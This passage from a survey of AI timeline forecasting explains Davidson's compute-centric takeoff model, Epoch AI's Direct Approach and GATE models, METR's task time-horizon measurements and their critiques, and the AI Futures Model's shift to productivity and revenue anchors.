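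Some recent work, such as *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), defines frontier AI by what systems can do and sets no fixed threshold for training compute. American federal policy has moved away from mandatory reporting. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access to new models before release and explicitly rules out licensing, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). An earlier outline had asked for 90 days.

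## Takeoff and growth models built on the report, 2021 to 2025

Davidson and Epoch AI built models in which weaker AI can affect when TAI arrives, which it cannot do in Cotra's model. Davidson kept Cotra's training requirement but rebuilt nearly everything else, and Epoch AI later tried to replace the requirement too.

### Davidson's growth report

Cotra defined TAI by a tenfold rise in economic growth, which leaves open whether any AI could cause one. Davidson asked in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) whether the world economy could grow by 30 percent a year this century, doubling every two to three years. Davidson thought this plausible if AI could replace human workers in most jobs.

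There is an obvious reason for doubt. Income per person in the richest economies has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years, in spite of many new technologies. But total world output grew faster and faster over the previous 10,000 years, and in the full version that Open Philanthropy published, Davidson explained both facts with the same theory. A textbook formula for output shows the idea:

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3),

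where Y is output, A is the level of technology, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and L is labour. Doubling capital alone raises output by 26 percent. Doubling capital and labour together doubles it, and any improvement in technology comes on top. Growth therefore accelerated while extra output also supported extra people, the loop that Karnofsky described in the "most important century" series, and settled down once richer families began having fewer children. With AI that could do people's jobs, investors could buy more labour by buying more chips.

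The growth report supports Cotra's definition of TAI but does not address her calculation of when it will arrive. It contains no anchors and does not estimate when the necessary compute will become affordable, so someone could accept all of it and still expect TAI to take a century.

### A second threshold

Davidson returned to the subject in 2023 with a model that does use the anchors. Open Philanthropy published a summary of it, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. Epoch AI coded the model and ran its simulations, according to Epoch's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

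Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from partly useful to far beyond human ability. Davidson measured the part of it between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. He weighted each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that firms would profit from automating the tasks and could do so within a year. The 20 percent starting point is somewhat arbitrary, but AI at that level could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

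Davidson used Cotra's probability distribution for the training requirement at the end of this stretch. He read its median as about 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms and raised it to 10^36, because automating every cognitive task is harder than transforming the economy. He also cut from 10 percent to 4 percent the probability that even the evolution anchor is too low.

Davidson needed a new estimate for the start of the stretch. He called it the effective FLOP gap, the ratio between the effective compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks and the amount needed for AI that can do 20 percent of them. His best guess was four orders of magnitude, with AI able to do 20 percent of the tasks at 10^32 FLOP and all of them at 10^36. He thought anything from one to eight orders of magnitude was plausible.

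The evidence for four orders of magnitude is thin. Davidson guessed that two more improvements like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would cross the gap. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, so his guess implies a gap of about five orders of magnitude. Brain size suggests a much narrower gap. Studies cited in the full *Takeoff speeds report* associate a 10 percent larger brain with roughly 4.5 more IQ points. A tenfold increase in size contains about 24 such steps, or some 110 points. If a model ten times larger needs a hundred times the training compute, two orders of magnitude would be enough to cross the gap. This estimate extends a weak correlation among people far beyond the measured range, and it ignores how uneven AI abilities are across tasks.

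Cotra's training horizon also affects the estimated size of the gap. If models with horizons of a few seconds can do a fifth of cognitive work but the rest requires horizons of months, the gap exceeds five orders of magnitude. Davidson gave this less weight than most of the other evidence because he considered the concept of a training horizon debatable.

### Investment that responds to AI

Cotra set the growth of spending in advance. In Davidson's model, investment speeds up once AI can automate about 6 percent of cognitive tasks, because governments and companies then recognize AI's value. The largest training run's share of the world's AI chips grows rapidly until it reaches a cap, while the world's total spending on chips doubles about every three years.

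| Input | Cotra, 2020 | Davidson, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Median requirement | About 10^35 FLOP for TAI | 10^36 FLOP for all cognitive tasks |
| Requirement for 20% of tasks | Not modelled | 10^32 FLOP |
| Limit on spending for one run | 1% of the largest national economy | About 1% of world output |
| Hardware | Price halves every 2.5 years | 5.2 doublings of FLOP per dollar for each doubling of past research |
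| Growth of hardware research | Not modelled | Doubles every 4 years after "wake up" |
| Algorithms | Requirement halves every 2–3.5 years | 1.25 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of past research |
| Growth of software research | Not modelled | Doubles every 2.8 years after "wake up" |

Davidson based the rates after "wake up" on loose comparisons, such as the growth of American defence research after the Second World War and spending by chip companies with quickly rising sales. He called the rates "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

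The hardware figure looks dramatic but has a slow effect because it depends on the accumulated total of all past research. If growth in yearly spending suddenly rises from 5 percent to 17 percent, the accumulated total takes about eight years to reach 10 percent growth.

Davidson's software figure keeps one of Cotra's weakest assumptions. The image-classifier data gave about 2.5 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of research, but Davidson halved this for the same reason that Cotra had slowed her own rate. He calculated that using 2.5 would bring full automation forward by about three years. Epoch AI's later estimates for language models suggest that he should probably have used a figure closer to 2.5.

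### The feedback loop

Davidson's treatment of research starts from a standard model in growth economics:

S = S₀ × (R ÷ R₀)^r.

S is software efficiency, meaning how much one FLOP achieves compared with a FLOP in 2020. R is the total research done so far, and S₀ and R₀ are the starting values of S and R. The exponent r is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research doubles. The same equation works for hardware, with FLOP per dollar in place of S.

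Each year adds new research, I, to the total. Until recently people did nearly all of it. As AI takes over some of the tasks, people and AI both contribute, and the model combines them with a formula that economists use for inputs that only partly replace each other. A simple version, which reproduces the limits Davidson gives, is

I = [f × (C ÷ f)^ρ + (1 − f) × (L ÷ (1 − f))^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here f is the share of research tasks that AI performs, C is AI labour and L is human labour, both measured in human workers. Dividing C by f and L by 1 − f gives the labour available for each task. The parameter ρ sets how much a shortage of labour on some tasks slows research overall. Davidson's best guess was −0.5, and more negative values mean tighter bottlenecks. Efficiency then grows at a yearly rate of r × I ÷ R. The full model also includes equipment, the computers needed for experiments, and a penalty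 for duplicated research.

Suppose that humans do all software research and that the total grows by 25 percent a year. Efficiency grows 1.25 times as fast, or about 31 percent a year, and doubles in 27 months. Then AI becomes able to do half the research tasks, supplying labour equivalent to four times the human workforce. The people who did those tasks move to the other half. The table shows one cycle of the loop, with the human workforce held constant.

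| Situation | Share of tasks done by AI | AI labour ÷ human labour | Research input | Doubling time of efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 0% | 0 | 1 | 27 months |
| AI does half the tasks | 50% | 4 | 3.6 | 7.5 months |
| Efficiency has doubled, same tasks | 50% | 8 | 4.4 | 10.6 months |
| Efficiency has doubled, more tasks | 60% | 8 | 5.7 | 8.1 months |

Once efficiency has doubled, the same chips can run twice as many AI workers. The gain is limited because people still do half the tasks and have become the bottleneck. The stock of past research is also 1.74 times as large, so a year's work adds proportionally less to it. Progress would therefore slow down if AI could still do only half the tasks. But better software also makes the next training run more effective, so AI can take over more tasks. If its share reaches 60 percent, progress stays almost as fast as before. Cheaper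 chips and higher spending, which the example leaves out, would speed it up further.

When AI does all the tasks, human labour drops out of the formula and the result depends on r. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. At Davidson's value of 1.25, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, so progress keeps accelerating even without more chips. At 0.8, the bottom of the range he tested, each doubling takes 19 percent longer than the last and the acceleration dies away. Davidson put the chance of a temporary acceleration from software alone at about 65 percent.

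Davidson also estimated how quickly the first doubling of efficiency would come. Perhaps 20,000 good researchers had needed two years to double efficiency, or 40,000 years of work. If the work becomes a hundred times harder by full automation, a doubling would take 4 million years of work. A developer who trained the system with 10^32 FLOP over four months, and then used a tenth of those computers for research, could run about 100 million AI workers. They would finish in about two weeks, though Davidson says roughly a month. The calculation assumes that each AI worker needs 10^16 FLOP per second, the figure Cotra had derived from the brain.

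### How long takeoff lasts

Davidson first estimated how long takeoff would last if AI did nothing to speed it up. Effective compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year on average, so a gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years to cross. A more careful simulation of human investment gave 12 years, and adding AI labour cut that to five.

A simplified version shows where most of this saving comes from. When a fraction x of the journey from no automation to full automation remains, AI has automated all but a share x of the tasks. Researchers concentrate on those remaining tasks, so progress runs at 1/x times its original speed, a gain that is small at first and very large near the end. The last 80 percent of the journey would take 0.8 units of time at the original speed. With automation it takes 0.8² ÷ 2, or 0.32 units, which is 2.5 times as fast.

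Epoch AI then ran 10,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from Davidson's ranges. The takeoff figures below cover only simulations in which full automation arrives by 2100.

| Percentile | Full automation possible by | Simulated takeoff | Davidson's own estimate of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2030 | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 20% | 2033 | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 50% | 2043 | 2.9 years | 3 years |
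| 80% | 2070 | 7.6 years | 10 years |
| 90% | 2100 or later | 12.5 years | 20 years |

Davidson's own range is wider in both directions because he allowed for a sudden jump in ability, which the model cannot produce, and for delays in collecting data, deploying AI and moving workers to new jobs. He expected AI to take less than another year to go from matching people at all cognitive tasks to far surpassing them.

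The medians are less exact than they look. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives another set of results, with full automation in 2045 and a takeoff of 3.6 years.

Alexander had earlier called this sort of gradual progress a slow takeoff. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023), he withdrew the phrase, comparing the forecast to skiing down Mount Everest, which is also gradual and continuous. The distinction between gradual and slow matters for safety work because in a three-year takeoff, researchers would have three years to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and governments would have about as long to react to any warning signs from those systems.

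### Why the date moved ten years

Davidson's model gives a median of 2043 when it uses Cotra's distribution, compared with 2053 in her model. Automation before TAI is the largest reason for the difference, but not the only one.

In the central case, AI can do a fifth of cognitive work at 10^32 FLOP. In Cotra's model, developers then cross the remaining four orders of magnitude at the usual pace. In Davidson's, the crossing takes about five years instead of 12, because AI begins to improve chips and algorithms and makes the economy richer, which provides more money for training. Davidson attributed about six years of the earlier date to such effects.

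Faster growth in spending brings the date forward by about two more years, and letting AI systems work on a problem for longer brings it forward by another five. OpenAI had found that generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and choosing the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Computers that can train a 10^36 FLOP system can also run an enormous number of copies, so Davidson reasoned that developers could reach full automation with a training run 10 to 1,000 times smaller and make up the difference after training. The three effects together bring the date forward by about 13 years, but other changes, including the harder target, delay it.

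In the model, a slower takeoff can therefore end earlier if nothing else changes. When the final requirement stays fixed and the gap widens, AI becomes useful sooner and has longer to speed up its own development. In practice, the obstacles that slow takeoff, such as firms struggling to use AI, might also reduce investment and delay everything.

The model's code also uses the width of the gap to set the requirements for the first few percent of tasks, so assumptions about the hardest tasks change the requirements for the easiest ones, which they should not. Raising the final requirement from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP while leaving the 20 percent level at 10^32 lowers the requirements for the easiest tasks, and the surge of investment arrives about two and a half years earlier.

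Davidson kept much of Cotra's report, including the distribution over compute requirements, the estimate of the computation needed to run a human-level system, and the caution about algorithms. The distribution matters as much as everything he added. When he replaced it with one centred on 10^31 FLOP, the median date moved from 2043 to 2034 and the median takeoff shortened to 1.7 years.

Davidson had the main idea well before publication. A commenter who had worked on the model's engineering wrote, in a December 2025 reply to Yudkowsky, that a spreadsheet version existed by December 2021. Davidson then spent a year adding features, answering reviewers and testing the results, and the report was nearly final before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. So the argument was available inside Open Philanthropy at least eight months before Cotra shortened her timeline for much the same reason.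 Another commenter in the same discussion thought her 2020 dates had been too late mainly because she had left out AI's effect on its own development.

Davidson wrote about his model in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, and a reader of the post later called it "still (unfortunately)" the best model of takeoff. Later forecasters, including the team behind the AI Futures Model, gave up the anchors but kept the idea of AI speeding up its own development.

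### A requirement without biology

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI tried to estimate the compute needed for training without using the brain as a reference. Their method, *The Direct Approach* (2023), derives this estimate from the scaling laws for language models.

In the scaling law that Ho and colleagues later extended, L − E is the part of the loss that a perfect predictor would avoid. It measures how far the model's writing differs from a person's, on average, for each token (a word or part of a word). Someone trying to tell the two apart collects a little evidence with every token. An ideal judge who wants to be right with odds of O to 1 needs to read about

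k = ln O ÷ (L − E)

tokens, where ln is the natural logarithm. If k is longer than a scientific paper, even this judge cannot reliably tell the model's papers from a scientist's. The model should then be able to do the scientist's writing, and whatever thinking shows in it, about as well. People are worse judges than this, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply k by a factor for human slowness.

With the constants from DeepMind's Chinchilla study, L − E is about 0.11 for a well-balanced training run of 10^26 FLOP, and an ideal judge needs around 21 tokens to reach odds of ten to one. If a person needs 50 times as many, a figure chosen only for illustration, the model can pass as human for about 1,000 tokens, or a page or two. L − E falls slowly, as compute to the power of about −0.15, so making the convincing passage ten times longer takes about 3 million times as much compute. A paper of 10,000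 tokens would need roughly 3×10^32 FLOP.

This result falls between Cotra's short-horizon and genome anchors, but it is weak support for either because the slowness factor is a guess and the calculation extends the scaling law far beyond the runs used to fit it. The calculation also subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in E changes the answer a lot.

Barnett and Besiroglu treated the result as a rough upper limit, because a model might do a scientist's job without writing exactly like one. The limit is less reliable for work that is mostly not written down. Published papers omit most of the failed experiments behind them, so a model could learn to imitate papers without being able to do the research.

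Epoch's method uses none of Cotra's biological quantities, but it still compares the compute required with what developers would be able to afford. The length of the text has the same role as her training horizon, though the compute required rises much more steeply with it. In Cotra's formula, a tenfold longer horizon requires ten times as much compute.

### Investors who look ahead

Davidson considered his treatment of investment a serious weakness because spending rises at a fixed point whether or not it would be profitable. Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI addressed this in *GATE* (2025), an integrated assessment model. Such models are best known from climate economics, where they link emissions and warming to the wider economy.

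*GATE* links three calculations. The first converts spending on chips and research into effective compute, the second converts effective compute into the share of tasks that AI can perform, and the third calculates what the economy produces with people, machines and AI together. Part of that output pays for the next round of chips. Investment depends on a choice between consuming now and consuming more later, so a large expected gain from automation encourages investment.

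The user must still supply an estimate of the effective compute needed for full automation, which the model cannot calculate. The estimate can come from the anchors or another source. An error in it now affects the forecast more than it did in Cotra's model. An estimate that is too low brings the automation date forward directly, and then further because investors in the model expect automation sooner and spend more to achieve it.

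Investors in *GATE* can foresee what compute will make possible, so they may also spend far more, and far earlier, than real investors would. Real companies must raise money from people who doubt the forecast, and a developer may capture only a small part of the value its AI creates. *GATE* is therefore more useful for working out what would follow from a given requirement than for predicting a date.

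### Bottlenecks and the last human tasks

Economists' main objection to all these models is that automating most of the work may not be enough to produce the growth they predict. An economy needs many inputs at once, and when some become cheap, the scarce ones limit total output. Farming and manufacturing became far more productive in the twentieth century but shrank as shares of the economy, while the shares of education and health care, which are harder to automate, grew.

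The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built this effect into a model of automation in 2017, and Davidson drew on their model for his takeoff model. Benjamin Jones also reviewed the 2021 growth report in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*. He called the report balanced and thought it engaged with a wide range of views.

Davidson's equation takes the objection seriously but depends heavily on ρ. If AI automates a share f of tasks and its labour is unlimited, output rises by at most

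(1 ÷ (1 − f))^(1 − 1/ρ).

With ρ at −0.5, the exponent is 3. Automating 20 percent of tasks can then nearly double output, automating half can multiply it by 8, and automating three quarters can multiply it by 64. With ρ at −2, the exponent is 1.5, and automating three quarters can multiply output by only 8. Davidson had only weakly relevant evidence for choosing between such values. An economist who expects tight bottlenecks can accept his model and still predict modest growth until AI can do nearly everything.

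Advocates of fast growth reply that the bottleneck disappears once AI can do every human task, because AI labour can then expand without limit. This is correct for cognitive work, but construction sites and chip factories still need equipment. Davidson guessed that unlimited AI labour with no extra equipment would multiply world output by about six. That limit is tight by the standards of his model, but reaching it would take nearly seven years at 30 percent annual growth, during which people and AI could build more equipment. Whether growth then continues depends on how quickly factories can produce the machines for more factories, which the model treats crudely.

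Davidson expected AI to improve much faster than the economy grew because AI research is less exposed to this problem. Software needs no building sites, and a laboratory can use a new algorithm without waiting for many customers or regulators. But experiments still take computing power, as one of Cotra's readers had objected in 2022. Davidson accounted for the possibility that this could slow progress, and still expected less than a year between full automation and far more capable AI.

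AI took decades to go from beginner to champion at chess and Go, which is another reason for caution about a forecast that it will cross the human range at most paid work in three years. Davidson replied that those programs had less investment and no help from AI in their own development. He also thought the relevant range was narrower for paid work, because beginners aren't paid. These are reasonable answers, but he acknowledged that the slow progress in games might instead mean that the gap, and therefore the training requirement, is larger than he had assumed.

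## Task length and benchmark trends replace compute anchors, 2023 to 2026

Davidson and Epoch AI modeled how AI might speed up its own development, but they still had to guess how much effective compute full automation would take. From 2023, more forecasters started from what AI systems could already do. They looked at the length of the tasks AI systems could complete, how fast that length was growing, and when it would match a real research project. These forecasts don't require an estimate of the brain's computation, and they can be checked against each new model.

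### Ngo's proposal

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, published an early version of the task-length idea in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). He called a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A one-second AGI can recognise objects and answer trivia questions. A one-hour AGI can sit exams and write short articles, and a one-month AGI can found a company or make new scientific discoveries. Ngo thought the systems of 2023 were one-second AGIs, close to becoming one-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from becoming one-hour AGIs.

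He expected long tasks to be harder because both people and AI systems struggle to stay coherent over time. Training on long tasks also takes more computation, a point for which he cited Cotra's report.

In the comments, Kokotajlo asked when AI would be able to work coherently for several days. Ngo guessed six or seven years, assuming t would grow tenfold every 18 months, but called the guess haphazard. That growth rate, a doubling every 5.4 months, turned out to be close to later measurements. Kokotajlo expected growth to start slowly and then accelerate. He thought systems that could do nearly all half-hour tasks would already be automating much of AI research.

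Another reader objected that two tasks of the same length can differ enormously. A person might take a month to summarise a 10,000-page book or to design a new kind of laser sensor, but only the second task requires concepts that nobody has written down. Ngo agreed that AI would not master all one-month tasks at once, but he expected it to master them closer together in time than people would otherwise think.

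### Three forecasts in November 2023

That November, in *AI Timelines*, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI compared their estimates of when AI could automate 99 percent of the jobs people then did fully remotely. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away (2027), Cotra's was 13 (2036) and Erdil's was 40 (2063).

Around the same time, Cotra launched an Open Philanthropy programme to fund tests of AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own. The tests used tasks that take experts 15 minutes to a few hours. She expected AI systems to need two to three years to reach top scores, but about a year later they were on course to do it in 12 to 18 months. This was the main reason she shortened her timeline.

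Cotra would have shortened her timeline further if AI had also become useful for booking flights and arranging meetings, as she had expected. Erdil moved his median from 40 years to 30 and found the growth in AI companies' revenue especially striking. Kokotajlo stayed at 2027. Cotra and Erdil both changed their forecasts because of what AI was doing, without a new estimate of the brain's computing power.

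### How METR measures task length

METR, a research non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, turned Ngo's idea into a measurement in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). The paper defined a model's 50 percent task time horizon as the time humans take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate. It credited Ngo with the idea and noted similar concepts in Cotra's report. Cotra and Karnofsky commented on drafts.

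The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six were single steps that took a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 took from a minute to 30 hours, and seven machine learning projects took eight hours each. A computer program could score every task.

Skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, made more than 800 timed attempts totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. For 21 tasks without human attempts, the researchers estimated the length themselves. They then gave each AI model about eight tries at each task and fitted a logistic curve:

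p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β).

Here p is the probability that the model completes the task, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's 50 percent horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β sets how steeply p falls as t increases.

OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Horizons at 80 percent success were four to six times shorter, which corresponds to a β of roughly 0.86. At that value, o3 should complete 80 percent of 22-minute tasks and about 22 percent of eight-hour tasks.

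A horizon of 110 minutes refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

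The horizon had grown from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon and found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days, with a 95 percent interval of 166 to 240. They trusted this rate more than any single model's horizon, because a batch of unusually easy tasks raises every model's estimate together and leaves the slope about the same.

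### Extrapolating to a month of work

Kwa and colleagues extended the trend to tasks that take a person one month, or 167 working hours. They chose a month partly because new employees often take about that long to become useful. To reach one month from o3's level, the horizon has to grow 91-fold, which takes 6.5 doublings.

| Doubling time | Basis | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 240 days | Upper end of the interval | July 2029 |
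| 207 days | Trend since 2019 | December 2028 |
| 166 days | Lower end of the interval | April 2028 |
| 143 days | Trend for 2024 models | November 2027 |

The researchers' own central date was mid-2029, a little later than December 2028, because o3 was above the long-run trend. Large errors in the measured horizon change the date little. If every measured horizon were ten times too long, models would reach a one-month horizon only 1.9 years later, assuming the horizon doubles every 207 days. Requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 would add about 1.3 years.

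These dates are for software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Ngo's standard for one-month AGI is far more demanding, because the system would have to beat most experts at most cognitive tasks.

### The task time horizon and the training horizon

METR's task time horizon is a test result with no direct link to the cost of training. It is easily confused with Cotra's training horizon, the time a model must act before it gets one useful learning signal. That horizon is an assumption about how developers train a system, and it directly affects the cost. A model could learn mostly from signals that come after one second of action and still complete tasks that take a person a week.

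Kokotajlo and Cotra disagreed about how much developers would train models on long tasks. In a comment on *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Kokotajlo wrote that he expected developers to train mostly on short tasks and then fine-tune a little on longer ones, whereas he thought Cotra expected a lot of long-horizon training. The rapid growth in task horizons fits Kokotajlo's view better but does not prove it, since developers have also been training models on longer tasks.

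### The newest models and the limits of the tests

In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of 228 tasks.

| Model | Horizon, 170 tasks | Horizon, 228 tasks | Confidence interval, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32–106 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | 58–170 |
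| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 170–729 |

Older models did worse on the new task set and recent ones did better, so the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributed this to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and people completed timed attempts at just five of those.

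By May 2026, the best models were close to the limit of what METR's tests could measure. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The chart could still distinguish a 2026 model from a 2024 one, but could not reliably rank models near the top.

That November, METR released a set with much longer tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

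Extending the 2025 trend from o3, at 207 days per doubling, would have given a time horizon of only about 13 hours by November 2026. A one-month horizon is about two doublings beyond a 40-hour week. At 3.6 months per doubling, it would be reached around the middle of 2027, two years earlier than the 2025 study's central estimate.

The longer tasks let METR measure progress beyond 16 hours again, but many of the times given for how long people take to complete them are estimates. The new set also includes work that a computer program cannot score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A task that every model fails cannot distinguish the newest models, but it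 does show that a one-week horizon on checkable work is very different from the ability to do a week of research.

### Criticisms of the trend

Much of the uncertainty comes from estimating how long tasks take people. Failed human attempts, small samples and rough guesses all affect these estimates, but METR's main analysis treats them as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for these problems. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. Individual horizons were much less stable, and counting the failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

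Task-length estimates also depend on whose work is timed. When METR tested real problems from its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. AI performance was in line with the contractors' times, so a one-hour horizon might correspond to only 3 to 12 minutes of a maintainer's work.

The choice of tasks can also change the measured rate. On SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of software problems, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days. They also rated their longer tasks for "messiness", which includes features such as changing conditions or limited resources. Models did worse on messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on more and less messy ones. This is some evidence that the trend extends to messier work, although even the messiest tasks were scored automatically.

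In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) questioned whether equal steps on METR's chart are equally difficult. They fitted a curve that lets a task's difficulty for AI rise unevenly with its length, and found that difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth from GPT-4 to the models of early 2025 was probably easier to achieve than it looked. But this cannot explain why horizons kept growing quickly afterwards, when those of the leading models already exceeded 30 minutes.

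Reliability is a more serious problem for anyone forecasting automation, because few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) highlights the large gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons. If an agent were equally likely to fail in each minute's worth of human work, its success rate on a task of length t would be 2^(−t/h), where h is its 50 percent horizon. A model with a 110-minute horizon would then be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of up to 1.6 minutes. The logistic curve with a β of 0.86 gives about 30 seconds. METR has too few tasks to tell which estimate is more accurate. It expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate, so dependable AI would follow the same path several years later.

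The fast part of the trend is short, and METR's 2025 estimate for 2024 and 2025 used only seven leading models. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after the January update, puts growth at tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once developers use a sizeable share of their computation for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. There was no sign of this slowdown by November 2026, since a doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year.

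### Epoch's combined index

A single benchmark stops being informative once the best models score close to 100 percent. Epoch AI's answer is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. It uses the same kind of statistics as school examinations, estimating the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together. In its basic form,

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

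where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Old and new models do not have to take the same tests, as long as enough models in between have taken both.

The drawback of Epoch's index is that its scores have meaning only relative to one another, whereas METR's scale uses human working hours. The leading score in mid-2026 was 161, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year. In early 2026, a forum user tried to predict METR's horizons from an extended version of the index, using eight models. Adding a ninth, Gemini 3.1, substantially changed the results.

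### From *AI 2027* to the AI Futures Model

Kokotajlo and colleagues used METR's trend in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which a fictional company automates its programming and then its AI research. The model behind the scenario gave Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, a median of December 2028 for the arrival of a "superhuman coder". His own median was 2030, to allow for mistakes in the model.

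A central question was whether each doubling of the horizon would take less time than the last. Kokotajlo had expected something like this in 2023. A reasonable argument for it is that an AI that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling would never reach.

If the first doubling after o3 takes 207 days and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the one-month horizon arrives in early 2028 instead of December 2028. The date for a task of ten working years, about 20,000 hours, moves from late 2032 to mid-2029. The horizon becomes infinite after 2,070 days, in December 2030. Whether doubling times shrink or stay constant matters little to a forecast that needs only a month-long horizon, but it dominates any forecast that needs a much longer one.

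The group's next model, the AI Futures Model of December 2025, forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Much as in Cotra's report, effective compute must rise to a required level before this happens. As in Davidson's model, AI can speed up this growth along the way.

The forecasters set that level using METR's horizon rather than a biological anchor. They estimated how the horizon rises with effective compute, chose the horizon an Automated Coder would need, and calculated the effective compute at that point. The result depends heavily on the chosen horizon. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows about 15-fold a year. If horizons rise tenfold a year, a one-month horizon needs about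 five times as much effective compute as a 40-hour horizon, and a ten-year horizon needs about 1,500 times as much.

### Productivity and revenue as new anchors

In mid-2026 the forecasters said this method had "huge weaknesses". They did not know which time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon is enough, and people still disagreed strongly about whether doublings would speed up. The forecasters kept the method but added two others and combined the results.

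Their preferred method uses coding uplift, the number of times faster programmers at AI companies work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

months remaining = D × log₂((U_AC − 1) ÷ (U_now − 1)),

where D is the doubling time in months, U_now is today's uplift and U_AC is the uplift an Automated Coder would provide. Kokotajlo's median values were 5 months, 2 and 20.

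| Uplift in mid-2026 | Reason for the figure | Months to an Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic staff, April 2026 | 13 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 |
| 1.2 | Upper figure from a METR study of programmers | 33 |
| 1.04 | Lower figure from the same study | 44 |

The target is easier to define than a horizon, but the starting point is still hard to measure. Staff who like AI may exaggerate how much it helps them, while METR thought its figures were too low because programmers who expected AI to be useful were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it. In the table, the differing estimates of present uplift alone move the date by more than two and a half years.

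The other new method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue is easy to observe, and customers presumably pay for useful abilities. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But a company can also earn more by cutting prices to win customers or by moving computers from research to serving customers, and no one knows what level of revenue would indicate an Automated Coder.

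The forecasters kept using effective compute after this change too. They fitted revenue to Epoch's index and modeled the index as a linear function of the log of effective compute. By then they considered it "increasingly fraught" to think that a single amount of training compute determines what a model can do.

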